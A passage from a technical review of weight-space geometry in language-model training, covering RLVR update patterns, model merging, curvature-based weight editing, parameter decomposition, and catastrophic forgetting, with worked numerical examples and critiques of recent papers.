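Zhu and colleagues also chose which weights RLVR could change in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

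| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Freezing the principal weights lowered scores by about two points, and training only the principal weights lowered them by over three. This is more direct evidence than the pattern of changed weights, because freezing a weight prevents even hidden changes. But the two results differ by only about 1.5 points, and two of the four tests have 30 problems each. The comparison also omits the starting model's score, so we can't tell what share of the improvement each run recovered.

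PiSSA is a version of LoRA in which the trainable part starts as the strongest components of the weight matrix. Zhu and colleagues tried it with RLVR on two models and found no clear gain over ordinary LoRA. At higher learning rates, training often collapsed. They attribute this to PiSSA forcing updates onto directions that RLVR would otherwise avoid.

Later results make that explanation doubtful. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports poor accuracy for both PiSSA (0.2%) and MiLoRA (18.0%), even though MiLoRA starts from the weakest pieces. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) finds that training collapses with both methods, after unusually large gradients and policy changes. Starting an adapter from the matrix's own SVD seems to destabilize RLVR, whether it uses the strongest pieces or the weakest.

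TinyLoRA improved Qwen's score with 13 numbers acting on the principal directions. This result and the off-principal account can both be true, because an unrestricted run shows which weight changes the optimizer tends to make, and other changes may also work. For example, if the loss depends on 10a + b, gradient descent mostly changes a, but training b alone would also work.

Ordinary RLVR could also barely change the directions TinyLoRA uses even if nothing steers its updates away from them. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, only four of the 16.8 million connections between input and output patterns link the two leading inputs to the two leading outputs. A random update would have about 0.00002% of its energy in those four, while TinyLoRA puts its entire update there. Because the matrix responds most strongly to those inputs, a small change may be enough to activate an ability the model already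 has.

So the two findings are compatible. Changing the principal directions may be sufficient for some improvements without being necessary.

### The same weights, but not the same direction

Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models that had the same starting weights but different training data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. In one attention matrix, this ratio was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If each run changed 60% of the weights, a ratio of 0.58 would mean that one run changed 73% of the weights the other changed, compared with 60% by chance.

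The chance figure is accurate only if every weight is equally easy to change. But the runs start from the same weights, so rounding makes the same small weights easy to change in every run. Rounding random updates to bfloat16 would give a fairer baseline.

To test whether the pretrained weights cause the overlap, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights within the attention heads of two layers and also shuffled the heads in one of them. Neither change affects the model's outputs. After training, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others.

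The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. But shuffling the heads moves the same weights to new positions, so the overlap at the old positions would fall even if training changed the same weights. Rotating the weights preserves their singular values and rotates their principal directions too. An update could avoid those directions equally well before and after the rotation, so the experiment cannot show that avoiding them causes the pattern.

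Wu and colleagues' *Sparsity Curse*, from June 2026, seems to report that RLVR updates do not share a pattern. In two pairs of RLVR models, the updates of the two models in each pair were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. They conclude that separate RLVR runs find different shortcuts, whereas SFT models converge along shared directions.

Zhu and colleagues record which weights changed, while Wu and colleagues record the direction of the whole update, including the sign of each change. The updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but are perpendicular.

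Wu and colleagues' figures show both effects in one pair of seven-billion-weight models. One run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%. The runs largely changed the same weights, since 11.5% of all weights changed in both runs, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance. The directions of these changes were unrelated, with almost half of the shared weights changing in opposite directions.

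DeepScaleR and a coding model called DeepCoder are an exception. Both changed 18.5% of their weights, and the changes had opposite signs for only a tenth of those. If the changes were similar in size, the cosine between the two updates would be above 0.5. The teams behind the two models overlap, so a similar training recipe may be responsible.

The comparison with SFT is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because Wu and colleagues report directions only for RLVR pairs. Their evidence about SFT comes mostly from merging. Averaging the two seven-billion-weight RLVR models gave 63.0% accuracy on MATH, lower than either model (72.5% and 80.1%) and lower than their starting point (71.5%). A merged pair of SFT models scored 71.9%, slightly above the better of the two. But for the 1.5-billion-weight SFT pair, every merging method produced a model that scored below the pair's average on MATH.

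Perpendicular updates do not obviously explain why merging fails, because they cancel each other less than opposing updates do. Averaging DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, whose weight changes mostly agreed, still cut accuracy on a coding test to 15.2%, from 32.9% and 36.6% for the separate models. Some scores may also reflect answer formats rather than ability, since DeepCoder scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K.

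The failure also does not seem to be general. *ISO* reports merging a mathematics model with a coding model, both trained with RLVR from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting model as Wu and colleagues' smaller models. The model merged by plain Task Arithmetic averaged 41.9% across nine measures, compared with 39.3% and 41.2% for the specialists and 30.0% for the starting model.

### Six ways to learn from the same answers

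In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared six losses on answers that a stronger model had already written. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct from the same random initialization.

| Loss | What it does with the answers | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates all of them | 1 |
| RFT | Imitates only correct ones | 0.98 |
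| RIFT | Weights them by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Scores them relative to others for the same problem | 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Favors a correct answer over a wrong one | 0.06 |

SFT, RFT and RIFT produced almost the same update, so dropping or reweighting the wrong answers had little effect on it. But part of the agreement comes from the shared random start. When Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same loss from two different random starts, the cosine similarity between the two updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate.

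Those two updates still seemed to do the same thing. Their leading output patterns matched almost perfectly, and a model halfway between the two had nearly the same loss. A cosine near zero between two updates is therefore weak evidence that the models have learned different skills. The same caution applies to the perpendicular updates in *Sparsity Curse*.

The starting model scored 94.0% on GSM8K. It scored 93.5% after training with DPO and 87% to 88% after training with the other five losses. But DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and only about 1,800 pairs of answers, compared with 75,000 single answers for the others, and its update was about a thirteenth as large. For SFT, a tenfold change in learning rate was enough to reduce the cosine to about 0.55. The experiment therefore can't show whether DPO's loss, its direction or its smaller step preserved the score.

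Nikolich and colleagues also ran GRPO online, with the model writing its own answers. The resulting update had a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the SFT update and was about a tenth as large, and accuracy stayed at 93.7%. Offline GRPO uses a similar loss, but its update has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the SFT update. The main difference between the two GRPO runs is who wrote the answers, which suggests that much of the direction shared by offline GRPO and SFT comes from training on the same fixed answers.

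## Removing weight directions and testing which abilities remain

To find out which weight directions a trained model depends on, researchers can delete some of them and test what the model can still do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions from a few weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The edited model could no longer recite most of the text it had memorized, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell by a third, but it did about as well as before on logic puzzles.

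Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire deleted the low-curvature directions and kept the high-curvature ones, which they associate with general ability. Their experiment can show which abilities need the low-curvature directions. It is weaker evidence about the high-curvature ones, because an ability that survives may depend on parts of the model they didn't edit. Testing whether general ability needs the high-curvature directions would require deleting them.

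### Estimating curvature in a large matrix

Since a token with activation a and error δ contributes δaᵀ to the gradient, moving a weight matrix slightly along the rank-one direction uvᵀ changes that token's loss at the rate (uᵀδ)(vᵀa). This is large only if the error points along u and the activation points along v. The Fisher matrix measures the curvature along uvᵀ as the average square of this rate:

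E[(uᵀδ)²(vᵀa)²]

The formula for all directions at once is E[(δδᵀ) ⊗ (aaᵀ)], where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the result has about 280 trillion entries.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes this manageable by averaging the two parts separately:

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[δδᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]

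Together, G and A have about 34 million entries. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the estimated curvature along uvᵀ is λμ, so two eigendecompositions are enough to rank all 16.8 million directions by curvature. The errors come from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labeled data.

K-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices. It also assumes that activations and errors are independent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this assumption is false in practice. A variant called EK-FAC corrects for this.

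K-FAC's independence assumption can make a rarely used mechanism look much flatter than it is. Suppose (uᵀδ)² and (vᵀa)² both equal 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 on all others. The true average of their product is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

### Why memorized text looks flat on average

Earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights ruins its recall and sharply raises the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues instead average the curvature over many passages, and on this measure memorization is linked to low curvature.

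For example, suppose a shared mechanism has a curvature of 1 on every example, so its average curvature is also 1. If a memorized passage gives another direction a curvature of 100, but only on one example in 10,000, that direction's average curvature is 0.01, which is 100 times lower than the shared mechanism's.

Averaging dilutes such directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but the Fisher matrix averages squares, which are never negative and so can't cancel. The average depends on both how often the model uses a direction and how sensitive the model is to changes along it. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one example in 100 and zero on the rest averages 1, the same as the shared mechanism.

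The edit works as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model, compute G and A for each matrix to be edited, and find their eigenvectors.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix W in terms of these eigenvectors, as C = U_GᵀWU_A. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
3. Rank the pairs (i, j) by their curvature λᵢμⱼ, which Merullo and colleagues call curvature mass.
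4. Keep the top pairs until they hold a chosen share of the total mass, and set all other entries of C to zero.
5. Convert the result back to an ordinary weight matrix.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first pair has 60% of the total, so with a threshold of 60%, the edit keeps that one entry of C and deletes the other three, however large they are.

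### From recitation to logic

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. In each layer, they changed two of the three matrices in the MLP, the feed-forward block that processes each token separately. To test memorization, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could produce the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotes.

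| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | BoolQ, 86.3% to 85.4% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | PopQA, 80.7% to 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Historical quotes, 99.9% to 16.1% |

The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on average.

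The loss in mathematics seems to come mainly from arithmetic errors. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same chain of thought as the original model and correctly worked out 80 and 160. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Results on other tests also fit this explanation, although not every wrong answer followed the original reasoning so closely. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scores fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

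The model may have memorized sums the way people memorize multiplication tables, or it may have a precise procedure for addition that it uses on few tokens. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, because either would have low average curvature.

Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model's knowledge of each country's largest city hardly changed, but its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting high-curvature directions and confining new training to the rest. The result above is a problem for such methods because arithmetic and rare facts may depend on the directions they leave unprotected.

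Some of the contrast between recitation and reasoning comes from the tests. A 48-token passage counts as recited only if every token is right. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 93% of the time would reproduce only 3% of the passages. The measured recitation rate is 8.8% under a looser test that accepts a 75% match, but even this test can exaggerate the loss, because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the passage.

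Some of the reasoning tests could not have revealed any damage because the unedited model did about as well as guessing. It scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% at tracking three, five and seven shuffled objects. Tasks the model could already do provide better evidence. After the edit, its score rose from 82.4% to 82.8% at working out who is telling the truth, and from 56.4% to 60.8% at putting three objects in order from clues.

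### How much the edit leaves alone

The edit changed only six of the model's more than 200 weight matrices, none of them in the attention layers. To answer a question from a source text or solve a logic puzzle, a model has to move information between parts of the prompt, which attention does. These abilities might therefore survive many kinds of damage to three late MLPs, even if the directions left in those MLPs have nothing to do with them.

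Keeping 60% of the curvature mass could mean keeping few directions or many, and Merullo and colleagues don't report how many they kept. The number could be small if a few directions have most of the curvature. If the curvature were spread evenly, it would be 60% of the directions, or about 10 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

*MAC* (2025) finds that K-FAC gives very few large eigenvalues in small vision networks. In language models, curvature can be spread much more widely. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) computes an effective rank for some matrices in Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The effective rank is the number of equally curved directions that would give the same spread of curvature. It was about 7,600 for one attention matrix and almost 3 million for one MLP matrix, which has roughly 25 million directions. A high-curvature subspace in an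 MLP is therefore not necessarily small, though the matrices Merullo and colleagues edited may differ.

### Does the curvature matter?

Merullo and colleagues compare K-FAC with two other ways of removing memorized text, but not with a random deletion of the same size. BalancedSubnet uses examples of the text to forget to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other method, plain SVD truncation, removes the weakest singular directions of a weight matrix and needs no data to find them.

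| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

SVD truncation suppressed recitation almost as well as K-FAC, so curvature isn't needed to suppress it in this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may pick out similar directions, because training may make a matrix most sensitive to the patterns that dominate its inputs. They did not test this directly. Their task-by-task results include BalancedSubnet but not SVD truncation, so it is unclear whether truncation would also spare logic and damage arithmetic.

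Edits with similar effects on perplexity can damage different abilities. The GSM8K score was 61.0% after the BalancedSubnet edit and 44.7% after the K-FAC edit, but BalancedSubnet lowered the score on a test of sports knowledge by 17.6 points, compared with 0.8 for K-FAC.

K-FAC had a clearer advantage over SVD truncation in a vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Both methods cut recall of these labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with truncation.

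An earlier paper, *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), found that removing the weaker singular components of selected matrices often improved language models without further training. The method, LASER, worked best on MLP matrices in fairly deep layers.

LASER has to search for the right layer, matrix and rank for each model and dataset. Some of the many edits it tries would improve a score by chance, so a fair test has to measure the gain on questions the search didn't use.

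*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports that when LASER corrects an answer, the full model has often predicted a generic word, such as one that commonly follows "in", while the truncated model gives the specific answer. The full model may therefore already contain the information it needs, but the weaker components of an MLP push it towards a more common word.

### Exact curvature in small networks

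In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) studied networks small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of approximating it with K-FAC. They added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a convolutional network until it classified every training image correctly. Then they projected one layer's weights onto its top Fisher eigenvectors.

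In the first layer, 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly the best accuracy on photographs, including new ones, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, adding eigenvectors raised accuracy on photographs and noise together, so no cutoff could separate the two.

The result also depends on the data used to compute the curvature. Bernstein and colleagues trained another network with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. In one of its late layers, the top eigenvectors favored the correct labels when they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labeled images, but the separation was weaker when they used all the images. When they edited all the layers together, the separation disappeared if they used all the images. If the same is true of language models, including more arithmetic in the text used for K-FAC might have protected OLMo's arithmetic.

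Layers also differed in small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. These models first get better at new problems, then get worse as they memorize the training problems. Deleting low-curvature directions from one MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new problems, but the same edit to the attention part of that block only hurt performance.

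Bernstein and colleagues also explain mathematically how the edit can delete useful information. In their linear model, r inputs carry information about the answer and d others are pure noise with variance 1. With n training examples, an informative input blends into the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 noise inputs and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Deleting the flattest directions then removes weak but useful inputs along with the noise. Something similar could explain why OLMo lost rare facts but kept common ones.

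### Many small mechanisms

K-FAC ranks weight directions by how much the network uses them across a whole dataset. A competing view is that a network consists of many small mechanisms, each needed for only some inputs, and has no general-purpose core.

Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, which they call quanta, roughly in order of how often each is useful. The loss can then fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. For example, if the kth skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k², then after the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining ones can reduce the loss by a total roughly proportional to 1/n. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several other explanations for the order, including the possibility that some skills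 are prerequisites for others.

To look for these skills, Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient for each token, scaled the gradients to the same length, and grouped tokens with similar gradients into 400 clusters. For a single weight matrix, the cosine between two tokens' gradients is the cosine between their errors multiplied by the cosine between their activations. Two tokens from similar text therefore have similar gradients only if their errors are similar too.

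The clustering assigns each token to one skill, though predicting a token may take grammar, facts and arithmetic at once. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic". The clusters also only group examples and do not show which weights carry out each skill.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a parameter decomposition method, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components and tries to make only a few of them necessary for any one input. The method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version to a complete language model with 67 million weights. Lucius Bushnaq also co-wrote the K-FAC paper.

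The newer version splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Unlike singular directions, these pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. A second network predicts how much each piece matters for each token. Training shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant, either by random amounts or by amounts chosen to change the model's output as much as possible, and penalizes any resulting change in the output. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces per token low.

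Bushnaq and colleagues had about 10,000 pieces in use across 24 matrices, while SVDs of the same matrices would give up to 18,432. Processing a token required 205 of the pieces in use on average, or 2.1%. Some of the new pieces have very specific functions. For example, two in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the pieces predicted to matter for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The pieces predicted not to matter can also have a large effect in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to shrink them. The version found after 20 search steps changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the version found after 160 steps changed them by 25.

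### Can both pictures be right?

The two pictures can both be right, because a direction can have high average curvature without belonging to a single shared mechanism. Suppose a network has 100 mechanisms, each used on a different 1% of tokens with a curvature of 1. Each mechanism's direction is 0.7 times a common direction plus about 0.71 times a direction of its own. The average curvature is then 0.49 along the common direction and only about 0.005 along each mechanism's own direction. K-FAC would rank the common direction first, and deleting it would damage all 100 mechanisms, even though the network has no general mechanism.

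A common direction like this could easily come from the inputs. Merullo and colleagues do not subtract the mean activation before computing A, so any pattern present in nearly every activation adds to the curvature, whatever the model does with it.

In an undated Goodfire research note, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether curvature can sort the rank-one pieces into mechanisms. The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. Grouping pieces that matter for the same inputs scored 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the known mechanisms. Grouping them by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25.

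Mayner also compared the groupings in the 67-million-weight language model. In one test, the model had to predict "her" as the next word after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". Switching on only the relevant groups restored 99.9% of the difference in log-probability between all pieces off and all pieces on when the pieces were grouped by shared use, but only 0.1% when they were grouped by K-FAC.

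This comparison gives grouping by shared use an advantage, because it relies on the same importance scores that the decomposition was trained to produce. In separate artificial decompositions where those scores were uninformative, K-FAC grouping did better (0.31 versus roughly zero). Still, the language-model result suggests that high curvature is a poor predictor of which weights work together.

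The pictures differ on whether a small set of directions serves nearly every task. The average of 205 pieces per token is compatible with both answers. Every token could use the same 150 pieces plus 55 specialized ones, or different kinds of token could use almost entirely different pieces. Counting how often the model needs each piece would help distinguish these possibilities. One could then delete the most common pieces and compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of rarer ones.

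## Why training on a new task damages old skills

Training on a new task can damage old skills even when no one deletes a direction. The damage depends on how far the weights move, and often more on the direction in which they move.

### Estimating the damage

Suppose a network has finished learning an old task, and new training then changes its weights by Δ. If the change is small, the old task's loss rises by about

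gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where g and H are the old task's gradient and Hessian before the change. At the end of training g is close to zero, so only the second term matters. Let c₁, c₂, … be the distances moved along the Hessian's eigenvectors, and λ₁, λ₂, … the curvatures along them. The second term is then

½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

Moving the weights along each direction adds to the old task's loss in proportion to the loss's curvature in that direction and the square of the distance moved. Moving forward or backward along a direction does the same damage, because the old task's loss was at its minimum before the new training began.

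In the valley from earlier, the old task's loss is (100x² + y²)/2, which has its minimum at x = y = 0. The new task's loss is (x + y − 1)²/2, so any weights with x + y = 1 solve it. Starting from the old minimum, gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at x = y = 0.5. This raises the old loss by 12.625, of which 12.5 comes from x. Changing y alone to 1 would have solved the new task just as well and raised the old loss by only 0.5, even though it moves the weights further (a distance of 1 instead of 0.71).

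The estimate assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning erodes safety behavior, argues that this holds only very near the starting point, because the sensitive directions rotate during training. As a simple example of changing curvature, if the loss is x²y²/2 and the weights start at x = 0 and y = 1, moving y to 3 leaves the loss at zero but multiplies the curvature along x by nine.

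### New gradients and old sharp directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that training on a new task changes a network along the old task's sharp directions far more than a random change would. In a network with millions of weights, a random change would hardly touch these directions because there are so few of them. They trained three kinds of image classifier on ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then on ten others. Nearly 10% of the first new-task update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of the old task's directions, about 170 times the share expected by chance.

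To measure what this does to the old task, they divide the second-order damage by its average for random changes of the same length:

α = d · ΔᵀHΔ / (tr(H) · ‖Δ‖²)

Here d is the number of weights, and tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. In the two-weight example, α is exactly 1 for gradient descent and about 0.02 for changing y alone. In Peng and colleagues' networks, α was on the order of 1,000 and stayed high over the 80 steps they tracked. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The second-order estimate accounted for the early rise in the loss on the old task but not all of the later forgetting.

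Peng and colleagues call this adversarial alignment, by analogy with an attack on the network's weakest points. Nothing in the new training refers to the old task, so the alignment needs an explanation. Similar data does not seem to be the full explanation, because the alignment also appeared when a network went from classifying photographs to judging the sentiment of film reviews, and when the new task used the same digits as the old one after a random rotation had scrambled all the pixels together.

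The proposed explanation is that training on the old task changes the weights in a way that also shapes the new task's gradient. The theory covers deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another. For a layer in the middle, let A be the product of the matrices before it and B the product of the matrices after it. If the layer's own matrix changes by D, the output for an input x changes by BDAx, so the old task is sensitive to D mainly along the strong directions of A and B. The new task's gradient for that layer is BᵀEAᵀ, where E combines the new inputs with the new errors, so it also depends on A and B. Training on the old task tends to make A and B nearly low-rank, which concentrates both the new gradient and the directions to which the old task is most sensitive in the same small subspace.

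For example, suppose A and B are both diag(3, 1), every entry of E is 1, and the old inputs are uncorrelated with an average square of 1. The curvatures along the layer's four weights are 81, 9, 9 and 1. The gradient's energy is split in the same proportions, so 81% of it lies along the sharpest direction, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This makes α 2.7. With two such layers on each side, A and B become diag(9, 1). The sharpest direction then gets 98% of the energy, and α rises to 3.8, close to the limit of 4 for four weights.

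For a network with L layers of width n, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on α of Ln/(2R). R is an effective rank, which is small if a few strong patterns dominate the old task's relation between inputs and outputs. With two layers, 784 pixels and an effective rank of 10, the bound is about 78. A single-layer network has no A or B, so the effect should vanish. In their digit experiments, the alignment stopped depending on the old task's rank when the network had only one layer.

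The forward half of this account fits what Ruscio and Thompson found in transformers, where the activations explained most of the gradient's concentration in the attention matrices. But the theory covers only the first step of training on the new task, and it assumes that the new data is a random rotation of the old. Peng and colleagues do not explain how the alignment arises in nonlinear networks. They also find that common projection methods, which the next section covers, lower α only from about 1,000 to about 100 because they address only the forward half.

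### Why a smaller change may not be safer

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that many methods for limiting how far or how fast the weights move only slow the damage. When a model trains on a narrow task under fixed conditions, its loss on that task and its broader abilities change together along one curve. These methods change how quickly the model moves along the curve, but not the curve itself. Two models can also end up equally far from the starting weights yet keep very different amounts of broad ability.

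The two-weight example behaves the same way. With any small step size, gradient descent moves along the line x = y. Stopping halfway, at x = y = 0.25, cuts the damage to a quarter of its final value, but also leaves a quarter of the new task's initial loss. Changing only y moves the weights off that line. The ICML paper likewise finds that escaping the shared curve requires turning the updates towards directions of lower curvature. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to hold performance on the new task fixed, because a method that learns less will usually forget less too.

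*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a related limit for fine-tuning on a few examples. Spillover here means a change in the model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning did not target. One motivating case was a language model that began to answer like someone from the 19th century after training on archaic bird names.

The argument is simplest if the outputs depend linearly on the weights. Each fine-tuning example then has a fixed gradient, which lists how its output responds to each weight, and gradient descent can move the weights only within the span of these gradients. To correct errors of total size r, the weights have to move a distance of at least r/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of gradients. Suppose that moving one unit in any direction within the span changes the other outputs by at least γ (as a root mean square).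 The spillover, defined as half the mean squared change, is then at least

½(γr/σ)²

In the two-weight example, r is 1, σ is √2 and γ² is 50.5, so the bound is 12.625, exactly the damage gradient descent did. Smaller steps don't help if the model still ends up fitting the new examples.

For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound that holds if the weights stay close to their starting values. The bound gets weaker as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least sensitive direction in the span, and a larger span is more likely to include a harmless direction.

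They tested the idea on synthetic data with a linear model and a small network that has one attention layer. In the small network, penalizing distance from the original weights made the weights move much less, but spillover was still large when the two groups of inputs overlapped strongly. Spillover also grew as the other inputs moved further from the fine-tuning examples, and they take this as evidence that similarity between inputs does not explain it. This test is less convincing because they increased the distance by making those inputs larger, and fine-tuning a linear model changes its output more for larger inputs, whatever their direction. None of the experiments used a language model, so the bird-name case is still only a possible application.

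### A forgetting law with the opposite sign

On this account, forgetting should fall as the new task's directions turn away from the old task's sharp ones. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a law for LoRA that goes the other way:

F = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

F is the amount of forgetting, and θ is the smallest principal angle between the two tasks' gradient subspaces. Steele fits the constants α and β to the data. This α is unrelated to Peng and colleagues' measure. Since 1 − cos²θ equals sin²θ, the formula predicts the least forgetting when the subspaces share a direction and the most when they are perpendicular.

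Steele describes sin²θ as the separation between the subspaces, reports a positive α of 1.93, and acknowledges that the result may seem paradoxical, so the positive sign isn't a misprint. The paper's explanation is that the more diverse tasks in these experiments also happened to be easier to forget. If so, the law describes a correlation in one set of experiments and gives no reason to avoid perpendicular updates. In one passage, the paper also states that projecting gradients to be orthogonal to earlier tasks drives 1 − cos²θ to zero, but by its own definition the term would become 1.

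The proof doesn't support the sign either. It first shows that forgetting is at most

‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ + ½M‖Δ‖²

where M is an upper limit on the curvature. This bound shrinks as the angle grows. The next line replaces it with α sin²θ + β, and no step in between turns the cosine into a sine. At θ = 0 the sine term is zero, so β would have to be as large as the whole of the first bound. The fitted value of β is −0.07.

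No formula for forgetting that uses only the angle θ can be right in general. Suppose the old task's loss is (x − 1)²/2 and training has brought x to 1. A new task whose loss is lowest at x = 1 causes no forgetting, but one whose loss is lowest at x = −1 raises the old loss from 0 to 2. The angle is zero in both cases. A task that depends only on some other weight is at 90 degrees and also causes no forgetting.

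Steele's measurements are mixed. On synthetic tasks with chosen angles, the correlation between sin²θ and forgetting was 0.994. But with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the correlation between angle and forgetting across task pairs was −0.507, the sign the second-order estimate suggests. Steele attributes this to a confounder, namely that tasks with similar representations have small angles and also transfer easily, so the model forgets them less. But that would make the correlation positive, not negative. A layer-by-layer analysis gave +0.525. Steele notes that with eight task pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the sign remains uncertain.

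Steele also tried O-LoRA, which pushes the adapters for different tasks towards perpendicular subspaces. Forgetting was 12.9% with O-LoRA and 13.5% with ordinary LoRA, a difference well within the noise. But the average angle between the subspaces was about 60 degrees with both methods, so the comparison can't show what a larger angle would do.

The paper's other main claim is that the adapter's rank hardly affects forgetting when the angle is large. This is a rough approximation at best, since forgetting on CIFAR-100 was 8.6% at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, finds that forgetting keeps growing with rank even after extra rank has stopped helping the new task, though this result comes from a simplified two-task model that can be solved exactly.

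Task similarity doesn't have a consistent effect in their model either. If the network has not yet developed specialized units for the first task, interference is greatest when the two tasks are moderately similar. This is plausible because tasks must overlap and conflict to interfere, and identical tasks don't conflict while unrelated tasks have little overlap.

### Intruder dimensions

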